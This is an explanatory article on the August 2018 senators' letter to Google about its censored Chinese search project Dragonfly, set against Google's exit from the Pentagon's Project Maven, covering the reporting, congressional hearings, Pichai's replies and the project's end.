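# The senators' August 2018 letter to Google on Project Dragonfly, and the contrast with Project Maven

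## Google, China and the Pentagon before August 2018

On 3 August 2018 six United States senators, led by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Marco Rubio, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about reports that the company was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The letter, as published by the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner in *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google’s Reported Plan* (2018), does not mention artificial intelligence (AI) or Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. Google had announced two months earlier that it would not renew its Maven contract.

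Critics of Google, including two of the six senators, compared the two decisions on other occasions. The history behind their argument starts with an earlier censored search engine.

### Google.cn, 2006 to 2010

Google began offering search in Chinese in 2000, from servers outside China. In the autumn of 2002 the site became unreachable for Chinese users for about two weeks, and after it came back Chinese internet providers filtered the traffic at the country's gateways. Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, told a House of Representatives committee in February 2006 that many politically sensitive queries never reached Google's servers, that the site was unreachable about 10% of the time, and that a Google page took more than seven times as long to load as one from Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine (Schrage, 2006, *Testimony of Google Inc*). Baidu's share of the market rose from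 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%.

Servers inside China would bypass the gateways. To run them, Google needed a Chinese licence, and licence holders had to remove whatever Chinese law forbade. Google accepted this condition and launched Google.cn, which the OpenNet Initiative dates to 25 January 2006. Two days later, McLaughlin (2006), the company's senior policy counsel, defended the choice in a blog post, *Google in China*. He wrote that "Filtering our search results clearly compromises our mission," but argued that failing to offer search at all to a fifth of the world's population compromised it far more.

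Schrage made the same case to Congress in more detail and acknowledged that Google also wanted the business: "It would be disingenuous to say that we don't care about that." He estimated that filtering would affect the results of fewer than 2% of queries, a figure that counts every search equally, however important its subject. He also described three limits that matter for the comparison with Dragonfly. Google would tell users whenever it had removed results, and it would keep the unfiltered Chinese-language Google.com open alongside the new site. It would also keep Gmail and its blogging service outside China, because a government may claim jurisdiction over data stored on its territory. Members of the committee were unpersuaded. Representative Chris Smith, playing on Google's motto "Don't be evil", said the company had become "evil's accomplice", a remark that The Intercept recalled twelve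 years later.

The arrangement lasted four years. In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China in which intruders stole its intellectual property. The attack also targeted at least twenty other large companies. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, disclosed it on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*. Google believed that the attackers had mainly wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and had largely failed, getting into only two accounts and seeing subject lines and account details but no message text. While investigating, Google also found that, separately from this attack, outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of human rights advocates in the United States, China and Europe, most likely through phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) or malicious software on the users' computers. The senators conflated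 the two findings in 2018 when they wrote of a cyberattack that had compromised dozens of activists' accounts.

Drummond said Google would no longer censor its results because of the attacks, the surveillance and a year of tightening limits on online speech. Chinese officials refused to allow this. On 22 March 2010 Google stopped filtering and began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. In June, after officials threatened to revoke its licence, Google replaced the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship reported in *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010).

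Google took its search service out of China but said it would keep its research work and a sales team there, so the move was only a partial withdrawal, though people often call it Google's withdrawal from China. By 2018 the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, kept most Chinese users from Google search, but the company was expanding its other business there. It announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, released a file-management app for Chinese users in May 2018 and put a drawing game on the messaging service WeChat that July.

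### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The software was meant to review the footage first. Conger and Cameron reported in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that first revealed Google's involvement, that the initial aim was to detect and identify objects in as many as 38 categories. Conger later said on PBS News Hour that the system would label cars, buildings and people. It also let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different places. The military had reportedly been using Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

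In a statement to Gizmodo, Google made its contribution sound modest. It said it was supplying programming interfaces to TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning software, for use on unclassified images. A spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive ...".

Google signed the 18-month Maven contract in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Reports of its value differ. Google told staff that it was "only" a $9 million project, according to The Intercept (2019). A source told Reuters that it was worth less than $10 million, out of an initial Maven budget of $70 million, while Conger recalled early numbers of around $15 million. These are all small sums for Google, and the larger attraction was the work that might follow. Leaked material showed that senior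 executives hoped Maven would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work. Conger, who had obtained some of the executives' emails, said that they had discussed at length how the public would see the deal, but had talked less about its ethics.

Many employees learned of Project Maven from an internal mailing list in late February 2018, shortly before Gizmodo's article. A petition to Pichai followed. It opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and its signers asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to the text IT-Online reprinted.

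The petition had more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* in the New York Times (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). By the start of June, Bloomberg was reporting more than 4,000, and a source told Reuters there were more than 4,600 (*Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*, 2018). *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) put the count at about 4,000 already in April, which is consistent with the Times count only if roughly 900 more people signed later that month. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition. Resignations came later and were far fewer. Fortune (2018) relayed a Gizmodo report of about a dozen on 14 May, and Reuters' source counted at least 13 by 1 June.

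Executives defended the work by saying that Google's tools did non-offensive tasks and would help save lives. A spokesman added that most of the signers had signed before the company could explain itself, according to a Times excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business and had pushed for the deal, argued the company's side in a staff debate against Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher and a leader of the protest. Google held the debate three times in one day so that offices around the world could watch. Greene insisted that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes, and Whittaker answered that it was hard to draw a line on how the military would use the technology, according to the Times account quoted in Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018).

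The two claims are compatible, which may be why neither side persuaded the other. Software that labels a truck for a human analyst does not fire a weapon, but the analyst may then help choose a target. Google's assurance about "non-offensive uses" covered a stage of the process that the Pentagon controlled. Some of the protesters objected to any military work, so no such assurance would have satisfied them.

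On Friday 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said. Google had decided not to renew the contract but meant to honour what was left of it, so its engineers had some nine months of Maven work ahead of them. The petitioners had asked for cancellation, and Conger pointed out two days later that they had not got it. By August, though, even reporters who followed the company closely were writing that Google had cancelled the contract. Google still wanted the Pentagon as a customer, and Greene's division was pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth billions of dollars. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its AI work, which left room for other work with governments and the military.

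### Dragonfly

The Intercept disclosed Dragonfly on 1 August 2018, citing confidential Google documents and unnamed sources. The project had begun in spring 2017 and accelerated after December 2017, when, according to those sources, Pichai met Wang Huning, a senior Communist Party figure and adviser to President Xi Jinping. Google's engineers had built an Android app, in versions named Maotai and Longfei, and the company had demonstrated it to Chinese officials. If they approved, a finished version could launch within six to nine months.

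The app censored both websites and searches. To identify sites to remove, engineers used 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had owned since 2008 and that passed visitors' searches to Baidu. A week after its first report, The Intercept explained the method in *Inside Google's Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018). The engineers sampled queries that people had typed into 265.com, looked at the sites those queries would return, and then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether the Great Firewall blocked them. This gave them a list of thousands of banned sites, which the app removed from the first page of results. The BBC and Wikipedia were among the examples in the documents. Users would see a notice that some results might be missing "due to statutory requirements", much as they had on Google.cn.

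The app would show no results for searches on a second blacklist. The blacklists also applied to image search, spelling corrections and suggested searches, so that the app would not accidentally direct users to a forbidden subject. On 14 September the outlet reported that the blacklisted terms included "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize" in Mandarin.

The Intercept's September article, *Google China Prototype Links Searches to Phone Numbers* (2018), also reported that prototypes tied each person's searches to their phone number, the detail that most alarmed human rights groups. Google would probably have to store the data in China, so the security agencies there might be able to find out who had searched for what. Gallagher (2019), the reporter who broke the story, added that the app would track users' location. Dragonfly would therefore have intruded on privacy much more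 than Google.cn, for which Schrage had promised Congress in 2006 to keep services involving personal data out of China. The senators did not have this report when they wrote on 3 August, but they did ask whether Google would hand over individual search histories.

Google would run the service in a joint venture with a partner company, which the documents did not name but which was presumably Chinese. In August, one source thought it likely that the partner could add terms to the blacklists without Google's approval, but could not confirm it. By September, sources were saying that the venture's staff would be able to update the lists. Either way, Google executives in California might have had trouble saying exactly what the service censored.

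Managers had briefed only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees, about 0.35%, on Project Dragonfly, and told those working on it to deflect colleagues' questions. When the story broke, managers cut off access to the documents. Google said only that it did not comment on "speculation about future plans".

The main claims held up well, although they came from anonymous sources and Google had stayed silent. Within two days, new sources inside Google had confirmed the plan to Reuters, the New York Times and several other news organisations, as The Intercept noted in *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, later described in The Intercept how he and other employees had searched the company's source code and found both the link to phone numbers and a blacklist that included "human rights".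 Staff were divided, as they had been over Maven. Some supported Dragonfly because they thought boycotting China would change nothing there.

### From the Maven contract to the August letter

- **September 2017:** Google signs the Maven contract.
- **October 2017:** An internal Google email about a Maven kickoff meeting quotes Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, as wanting AI built into every future system the Pentagon deploys in the field, according to Reuters.
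- **December 2017:** Pichai reportedly meets Wang Huning.
- **6 March 2018:** Gizmodo reveals Google's work on Maven.
- **4 April 2018:** The New York Times reports the employees' petition.
- **1 June 2018:** Greene tells staff that Google will let the contract lapse in March 2019.
- **7 June 2018:** Google publishes its AI Principles.
- **20 June 2018:** Rubio, Senator Tom Cotton and three House members write to Pichai about Google's partnership with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The date comes from MeriTalk.
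- **July 2018:** Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, tells staff to be ready to launch Dragonfly at short notice, according to The Intercept.
- **1 August 2018:** The Intercept discloses Dragonfly.
- **3 August 2018:** Rubio, Cotton, Warner and three other senators send Pichai the August letter.

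## What the senators wrote and how Google answered

### The June letter

Members of Congress were comparing Google's treatment of the Pentagon with its business in China six weeks before The Intercept disclosed Dragonfly. On 20 June 2018, Rubio and Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to Pichai about Google's "strategic partnership" with Huawei. Three members of the House joined them: the Republicans Liz Cheney and Michael Conaway and the Democrat Dutch Ruppersberger.

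Most of the letter, which the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2018) published in full, explains why the senators distrusted Huawei. They cited a 2012 report by the House intelligence committee, a February 2018 hearing at which the heads of six intelligence agencies warned Americans not to use Huawei products, and a bill to stop the government from buying the company's equipment. They did not say what Google's partnership with Huawei consisted of. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers question Google-Huawei partnership* pointed to a deal from earlier that year to put Android Messages, Google's texting app, on Huawei phones.

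Near the end of the letter, the lawmakers wrote that they regretted Google's refusal to renew the Maven contract and were "even more disappointed" that the company was apparently "more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the U.S. military". They asked Pichai why he would work with Huawei but not with the American armed forces, and how he planned to reduce the risks. They also wrote that Maven used AI "to improve the accuracy of U.S. military targeting", partly to spare civilians. Google had been telling the press that its software only flagged images for people to review. Although the lawmakers wanted Google to stay in Maven, their description of the project was closer to the protesting employees' than to the company's.

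In public, Google answered only the part about Huawei. It told Caixin Global, for *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Google to Ditch Huawei* (2018), that it had agreements with dozens of device makers around the world, that these gave no special access to user data, and that it looked forward to answering the lawmakers' concerns. The point about data was also relevant to a separate inquiry. Two weeks earlier, according to Nextgov/FCW, Warner had asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether it shared user data with Chinese firms such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Tencent, because Facebook had just admitted to such arrangements. Google's statement described the Huawei deal reasonably, since supplying a messaging app to a phone maker is ordinary business for the company behind Android, but it did not explain why Google was leaving Maven.

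### The August letter

Three Democrats (Warner, Robert Menendez and Ron Wyden) and three Republicans (Rubio, Cotton and Cory Gardner) wrote the letter of 3 August. They called the reported plan "deeply troubling" and said it risked making Google "complicit in human rights abuses". They reminded Pichai of the praise Google had won in 2010 for ending its own censorship. As a recent example of Chinese censorship, they noted that "vaccine" had become one of the most restricted words on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, after a scandal over faulty vaccines. They wrote that making the world's biggest search engine comply with Chinese rules would be "a coup" for Beijing and a bad precedent for other companies.

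They then put nine questions to Pichai, in six bullets, as the text from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner shows. In substance, they asked:

- whether Google was developing a censored search engine or other censored apps for China, and whether this would be part of a joint venture with a Chinese company;
- what had changed since 2010 to make Google comfortable with Chinese censorship;
- whether Google's deal with Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, had any connection with the search app;
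- which blacklist Google was using, and whether there were any words it would refuse to censor;
- whether Dragonfly's managers would have to attend official training in "Marxist news values" and "socialist values";
- whether Google would give individual users' search histories to the Chinese authorities, and why it trusted its local partner to respect any protections for users.

The senators' question about Tencent mistook a patent licensing agreement for a joint venture. They described the deal as a "technology cross-licensing joint venture" and asked about Google's decision "to enter a joint venture with Tencent". In January 2018 the two companies had agreed to license each other's patents for a broad range of products, according to Fox Business' *Google and China's Tencent Find Being Friends Has Benefits*. Such an agreement lets each side use the other's patented inventions without fear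 of a lawsuit, but it does not create a shared business. Samsung and Apple have signed similar agreements.

The difference matters because China often admits a foreign firm only if it forms a joint venture with a domestic one, so a joint venture with Tencent would have supported the senators' inference that Google was preparing to return. A patent licence is much weaker evidence of that, although the companies did say they were open to more cooperation. The leaked Dragonfly documents did include plans for a joint venture with an unnamed partner, so the senators' broader question about a Chinese partner was a good one, even though their example was wrong.

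*Senators Demand Answers About Google's Censored Chinese Search Engine* (Morris, 2018) took the Tencent passage further than the senators had, suggesting that Chinese firms might steal Google's technology or use it in products that hid Google's involvement. The senators complained that Google was getting close to companies that, in a phrase they quoted from the Financial Times, were "inextricably linked with the Chinese state". They also objected to Google's $550 million investment in the online retailer JD.com.

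The senators based their case on human rights and on Google's own conduct in 2010. They cited Google's unofficial motto, "Don't be evil", as an ethical standard and asked Pichai to explain how Dragonfly could be reconciled with it. They did not mention Maven, Huawei, or the AI Principles, which Google had published eight weeks earlier. A senator could therefore sign the August letter without taking any view on whether Google should work for the Pentagon. Cotton and Rubio, who had expressed such a view in June, also signed.

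### Cotton's statement of 5 September

Cotton brought the two complaints together a month later, at a hearing where the Senate Intelligence Committee was questioning Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, and Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive. Warner had planned to ask Pichai about China there, but Pichai refused to appear, according to The Intercept's *Google Executive Declines to Say If China Censors Its Citizens* (2018). Cotton spent part of his time addressing what he called "the Google chair", which was empty.

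Google may have stayed away, he said, because it had ended its cooperation with the American military on AI "at the very same time" that it was cooperating with the Chinese Communist Party on AI and partnering with Huawei. He added that, according to "credible reports", Google was working on a search engine that would satisfy the Party's censors. He suggested that the company had sent no witness because it had no answer. He then asked Sandberg and Dorsey whether their companies would ever "privilege a hostile foreign power over the United States". Both said no, though Sandberg added that she did not know the specifics, according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

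Cotton named neither Maven nor Dragonfly, but his descriptions leave little doubt about which projects he meant. He was careless with some of the facts. Google's Maven contract still had six months to run, and he gave no example of AI work that Google was doing with the Communist Party.

| | June letter | August letter | Cotton's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Cotton, Rubio, Conaway, Cheney, Ruppersberger | Warner, Rubio, Menendez, Cotton, Wyden, Gardner | Cotton |
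| Project Maven | Yes | No | Yes, though not by name |
| Google's AI work in China | No | No | Yes |
| Huawei | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dragonfly | No (not yet public) | Yes | Yes, though not by name |
| Tencent and JD.com | No | Yes | No |
| AI Principles | No | No | No |
| "Don't be evil" | No | Yes | No |

Only Rubio and Cotton signed both letters.

### Pichai's reply

Pichai had answered the August letter on 31 August, five days before the hearing. The public did not see his reply until October, when The Intercept obtained it and quoted from it in *Google CEO Tells Senators That Censored Chinese Search Engine Could Provide “Broad Benefits”* (2018).

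He wrote that Google was "thoughtfully considering a variety of options" for serving users in China. A search service there could have "broad benefits inside and outside of China", he wrote, but it "remains unclear" whether Google "would or could" release one. He said the company was committed to access to information, freedom of expression and privacy, while also "respecting the laws of jurisdictions in which we operate". He did not use the word "censorship" in his reply. He offered to brief the senators if Google ever had something to announce.

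According to The Intercept, he answered none of the senators' nine questions. He came closest on whether the project existed, but the senators had asked whether Google was *developing* a censored search engine, and he replied that it was unclear whether Google would *release* one. Google's executives kept answering questions about development this way for the rest of the year. Warner said he was "really disappointed" and that Google "owes us some honest answers".

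The reply is also hard to reconcile with what Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, told the Dragonfly team on 18 July. The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China* (2018) printed his remarks. He said the launch was six to nine months away, or between January and April 2019, and he wanted the software ready so that Google could take it "off the shelf" and deploy it quickly. About 300 people had worked on the project, most of them full-time. When a BBC reporter asked Gomes about China in September, he said "all we've done is some exploration".

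The full transcript is less damning than the headline. Gomes also told the team that "we shouldn't put too much definite into the timeline", and he spoke of a window for launching "if it ever comes". Google needed Beijing's approval, and the US-China trade war had slowed the talks. So Pichai could truthfully say that he did not know whether Google could launch. But he left out that Google had a large team, a target date and negotiations under way, which the senators were trying to find out. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) quotes a source on the project who said it had been run "with 100 percent intention of launch from day one".

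Remarks at the July meeting also come closest to explaining what had changed since 2010. Gomes said that China was Google's biggest opportunity to reach more people, and that working there would teach the company about innovations "that we are otherwise blind to". Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, said that Chinese officials had become noticeably friendlier. In the reported remarks, neither man cited any loosening of censorship.

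### From silence to "terminated"

On 13 September, sixteen House members led by the Democrat David Cicilline also sent Pichai a letter. Four were Republicans, including Michael McCaul, the chair of the Homeland Security Committee. The members asked, among other things, how Google would keep its products from exposing people in China, including Americans, to surveillance. Google declined to discuss the letter with The Washington Times (2018). It had already called its work on search "exploratory" and said it was "not close to launching a search product in China".

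Google first confirmed the project on 26 September. "There is a Project Dragonfly," its chief privacy officer, Keith Enright, told the Senate Commerce Committee, but he said he was "not clear on the contours" of it. When the Republican Ted Cruz asked whether China censors its citizens, Enright said he was not sure he had "an informed opinion". It is hard to judge how much he knew. Dragonfly's managers had kept privacy staff away from much of the work, but the two groups had been in dispute since August.

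Vice President Mike Pence joined the criticism on 4 October, saying in a speech on China policy that Google should "immediately end development" of Dragonfly. *White House to Google* (Fleishman, 2018) noted that he said this "almost in passing", amid complaints about trade, espionage and religious persecution.

Pichai faced questions in person on 11 December, before the House Judiciary Committee. He said that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China and called Dragonfly an internal effort. "At one point, we had over 100 people on it," he said, which was about a third of the number The Intercept (2018) reported from its sources. Tom Marino, a Republican member, asked what user information Google would share with the Chinese authorities, a question the senators had also asked in their August letter. Pichai said that Google would look at the conditions for operating there. Cicilline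 asked him to rule out launching a tool for censorship or surveillance in China while he was chief executive. Pichai would not, and said that Google wanted to "explore possibilities". *“No” to a Google Search Engine with Chinese Characteristics* (Human Rights in China, 2018) called this answer a "cynical mockery" of the concerns about Dragonfly.

Within days Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives in charge, told the Dragonfly team that Google would move them to other budgets. "Currently we have no plans to launch," he wrote in a confidential message that The Intercept (2019) later obtained. Some employees did not believe that the work had stopped, so they began monitoring the project's code. They counted about 500 changes in December and just over 400 in January and February combined. The code had normally received between 150 and 500 changes a month since August 2017, so activity in the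 new year was close to the bottom of that range. This fits what some of The Intercept's sources suggested, that engineers were finishing old tasks.

In March 2019 Google told The Verge, a technology news site, that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly". Google's best-known statement on the project came on 16 July, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing about whether its search results disfavoured conservatives. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of public policy, did not mention China in his prepared testimony. When the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google had abandoned Dragonfly, Bhatia answered, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), published by Hawley's office. BuzzFeed News pointed out in *A Google VP Told The US Senate* that Bhatia did not explicitly rule out building other tools for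 China.

Senators kept raising the complaint in the June letter after Dragonfly ended. Three weeks after the hearing, Hawley, Cotton and Rubio wrote to Pichai again, this time about reports that Google and Huawei had worked together on a smart speaker. They accused Google of trying to "downplay your involvement in China" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senators Hawley, Cotton, and Rubio Demand Answers on Google’s Relationship with Huawei*, 2019).

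### Why Dragonfly ended

In the exchange that Hawley's office published, Bhatia gave no reason for the termination. Sengupta blamed "many unknowns" about the market and wrote that managers had already told staff in July that they could not make much progress. This account is hard to reconcile with Gomes's remarks the same month, and it omits everything that happened after the leak.

The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) gives the most specific explanation. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review any analysis of people's searches, but nobody had told them that Dragonfly's engineers were using queries from 265.com to build the blacklist of websites. The privacy staff learned of this from The Intercept's August reporting and confronted the executives in charge. Google then barred the team from using the data, which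 one source called "integral to Dragonfly." The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which differ too much from searches inside China to give accurate results. Google moved several groups of engineers to work on projects for other countries.

This account rests on two anonymous sources, but it explains how the work stalled, which the other explanations do not. Still, the privacy team does not deserve all the credit. Privacy staff had objected before and lost, and the main difference in 2018 was that the public knew about the project. In 2017 Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer, led a privacy review of Dragonfly and warned that Google would become part of China's surveillance system. By Zunger's account, Beaumont told the reviewers, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." The Intercept reported that Pichai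 and other leaders later met to discuss the review without telling Zunger, and that the project went ahead.

Dragonfly was public because people inside Google had leaked it. As a form of staff protest, the leaks therefore mattered at least as much as the petitions and resignations that followed. *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (Harding, 2019) instead gives employees and public opinion most of the credit, based on the open protest. One employee told The Intercept that the Dragonfly managers' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations".

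Congress probably had less to do with stopping the engineers. Pichai ignored the senators' questions without visible consequences, and the dispute over the 265.com data began months before he testified. But two of The Intercept's sources thought that backlash inside and outside the company had forced executives to shelve the launch, and Congress was part of that backlash. Congress more clearly affected what Google said. Enright, Pichai and Bhatia each conceded something at a hearing that the company had not volunteered, and once Bhatia had told the Senate that Dragonfly was over, Google could not easily revive it in secret.

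Dragonfly might never have launched even without the leak. In July 2018, before any outsider knew of the project, managers were telling staff that the trade war was the main obstacle, because Google could not launch without Beijing's approval. Nothing in the reporting indicates that Beijing ever gave it.

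## Was Google applying a double standard?

Google's critics wanted different things from it. Cotton wanted the company to return to Maven and abandon Dragonfly. Human rights groups wanted it to abandon Dragonfly regardless of its work for the Pentagon, and many of its employees wanted neither project. Google's managers had been pursuing both since 2017.

### The arguments on each side

Cotton said in a September 2018 statement, quoted in Axios' *Google's China project unites angry employees and frustrated Congress*, that Google's executives should "reject Beijing's repressive censorship and reconsider their decision" to stop working on Maven.

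Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, had made a fuller case at a conference in June, before the Dragonfly story broke. He said the Pentagon had started with drone footage because it considered this "the absolute least objectionable thing" to ask for, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. If Google would not help even with that, the Pentagon could hardly expect its help with anything more. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reported his view that Google was creating a moral hazard for itself and its employees.

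Work also pointed to Google's new AI centre in Beijing. China had adopted a strategy of "civil-military fusion", which ties companies and universities to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army. Work told Breaking Defense (2018) that anything going on at the centre "is going to be used by the military". He was comparing two cases of AI research, so his argument is stronger than the June letter's, which compared Maven with a deal about phones.

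The human rights groups' objection to Dragonfly did not depend on a comparison with Maven. On 28 August 2018 fourteen organisations, including Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders, wrote to Pichai in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2018). They called Dragonfly "an alarming capitulation" and argued that a company has a duty to respect human rights whether or not a state meets its own duties. By that reasoning, Google could not excuse the censorship by pointing out that Chinese law required it, and no amount of work for the Pentagon would have made Dragonfly acceptable. The groups mentioned Maven once, as another case in which whistle-blowers had alerted the public.

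The six senators' August letter rested on similar grounds, and Warner kept to them afterwards. He told reporters that Google's employees "should be critical" of a censored search engine and of joint AI research in China, where he thought the government had co-opted most companies. He did not mention Maven in the remarks Axios quoted.

On 27 November a group of Google employees published an open letter under their own names, which Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* reprinted. The letter had ten signatures at first and more than 600 by the end of the week, according to Gizmodo Australia. The signers objected to "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable, wherever they may be", and wrote that their opposition was "not about China". They feared that after Dragonfly Google would find it harder to refuse other governments the same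 concessions. They listed Maven among "a year of disappointments". Meredith Whittaker, who had argued against Maven in the staff debate that spring, was one of the signers.

Pichai defended Dragonfly in public that October, at an event hosted by Wired. He said Google was "compelled by our mission" to provide information to everyone, and that China had 20% of the world's people. He said people searching for cancer treatments in China might find fake ones, while Google could show them real ones (*Google’s CEO Says Tests of Censored Chinese Search Engine Turned Out Great*). He had addressed Google's work with the Pentagon in June, promising that the company would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

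### Did leaving Maven mean preferring China?

The lawmakers who signed the June letter moved from two business decisions to a claim about loyalty. Their reasoning, in the text from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, comes to this:

1. Google refused to renew Maven, so it is unwilling to support the American military.
2. Google has a partnership with Huawei, and Huawei has extensive ties to the Chinese Communist Party, so Google is willing to support the Party.
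3. Google is therefore more willing to support the Party than the American military.

BGR's *US lawmakers urge Google to reconsider partnership with Huawei* (2018) replied the next day that there was "obviously" no connection between the two decisions. It argued that leaving Maven did not imply a preference for the Party, and that nothing suggested Google was helping Huawei more than it helped other Android phone makers.

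This reply only partly works. The lawmakers did not need to show that one decision had caused the other, because a company is inconsistent if it turns one customer away for a reason that it ignores with another, even if the two decisions are unrelated. But the critics then have to identify that reason, and the June letter does not give one. Google's employees had objected to Maven because it was military work. Putting a texting app on a Chinese phone is not, so Google could object to Maven and accept the app without contradiction. A closer comparison would be Google analysing drone footage for the People's Liberation Army, and none of the critics produced an example of that.

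The first premise is also too broad. One lapsed contract is weak evidence of Google's stance toward the whole military, particularly when the company was still doing other work for it. The critics got more evidence later in 2018, when Google cited its values in dropping out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. But Google's line between acceptable and unacceptable military work was not obvious. A commentary on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2018), mocked the idea that military training has nothing to do with injuring people.

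The second premise grew stronger over time. The smart speaker that Google and Huawei planned for American homes suggested a closer relationship than Google had indicated in 2018. Dragonfly was much better evidence than either product, because removing what the Party's censors want removed serves the Party, even if users also get better medical information. A phone does not serve the Party just because its maker has ties to it.

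### Should an American company treat governments alike?

Cotton raised this question with Jack Dorsey of Twitter on 5 September 2018, just after making his remarks about Google. The printed record is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on Foreign Influence Operations’ Use of Social Media Platforms* (2019).

Cotton began with Dataminr, which gives customers access to Twitter's data. He had seen reports that Dataminr had stopped working with the CIA while continuing to work with Russia Today, which he described as a proxy for Russian intelligence. Dorsey confirmed that Dataminr no longer served Russia Today, but he would not reconsider the decision about the CIA. He said Twitter had a long-standing global rule against using its data for round-the-clock surveillance, and that an agency that needed something could bring a legal order.

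Cotton asked Dorsey whether he saw a difference between cooperating with the American government and cooperating with the Russian or Chinese government. "I'm not sure what you mean," Dorsey said. He agreed that Twitter was an American company. When Cotton asked whether he wanted America to remain the dominant superpower, Dorsey replied that he wanted Twitter to "continue to help everywhere we serve" and to apply its terms consistently. Cotton said he disagreed with "any imperative to be consistent" between the United States and countries like China and Russia, and asked whether Dorsey would also be even-handed between China and Taiwan. Dorsey then narrowed his claim, saying that he had meant only the terms of service and that there would always be exceptions, which should go through "due legal process".

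Cotton closed by urging technology companies to be "partners in the fight against our adversaries" instead of neutral arbiters. He wanted American companies to apply a double standard in favour of the United States, so his complaint was that Google seemed to favour the other side, not that it had a double standard. The employees who signed the November letter did ask for a single standard.

Under Dorsey's rule, a company judges a request by its content, regardless of which government makes it. This policy is coherent, and it would let a company refuse drone analysis to every army and censorship to every state. But the term "legal process" creates a problem, because Chinese law requires internet companies to censor, to store users' data in the country and to assist the security agencies, as the human rights groups told Pichai. A company that promises to follow the law everywhere therefore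 applies the same rule to the American and Chinese governments but does very different things for them. Pichai relied on much the same idea when he wrote to the senators about respecting local laws. Twitter did not face this problem because China had blocked it.

Moore (2019), in *Trump's Techno-Nationalism*, argued that Washington had historically declined to use American firms as arms of the state, and that a duty to serve the government would turn this custom "on its head in favor of China's". After all, the American case against Huawei was largely that it acted as an agent of Beijing. Moore also thought the duty would be bad for business, and cited Japan, where the most successful firms had been those with the least state support. He accepted that American companies should not contribute to the repression of China's Uighur minority, so his objection to a patriotic duty left room for moral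 limits.

General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the best answer to Moore. He said he had told companies that "we're the good guys" and that the American system had allowed them to thrive. His argument appeals to gratitude and shared values, and a senator can make it without claiming that Google has a legal duty to take a contract. Even Senator Josh Hawley, one of Google's harshest critics, said that not wanting to work with the Defense Department "is one thing". He found it extraordinary that Google would do this while also working in China.

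### Did Google's work in China help the Chinese military?

Dunford and Hawley were speaking at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 14 March 2019. Patrick Shanahan, by then acting defence secretary, had referred in his written testimony to "some U.S. companies" that had ethical qualms about the Pentagon but still worked in China. "I think we're talking about Google," he told the committee, according to Doubleday's (2019) *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*.

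Hawley then asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work that at least indirectly benefited the Chinese government. Shanahan said he had not heard the word "refuse", but that there was "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". Dunford first agreed that the benefit to China's military was indirect, then said, "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military." The transcript is in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019).

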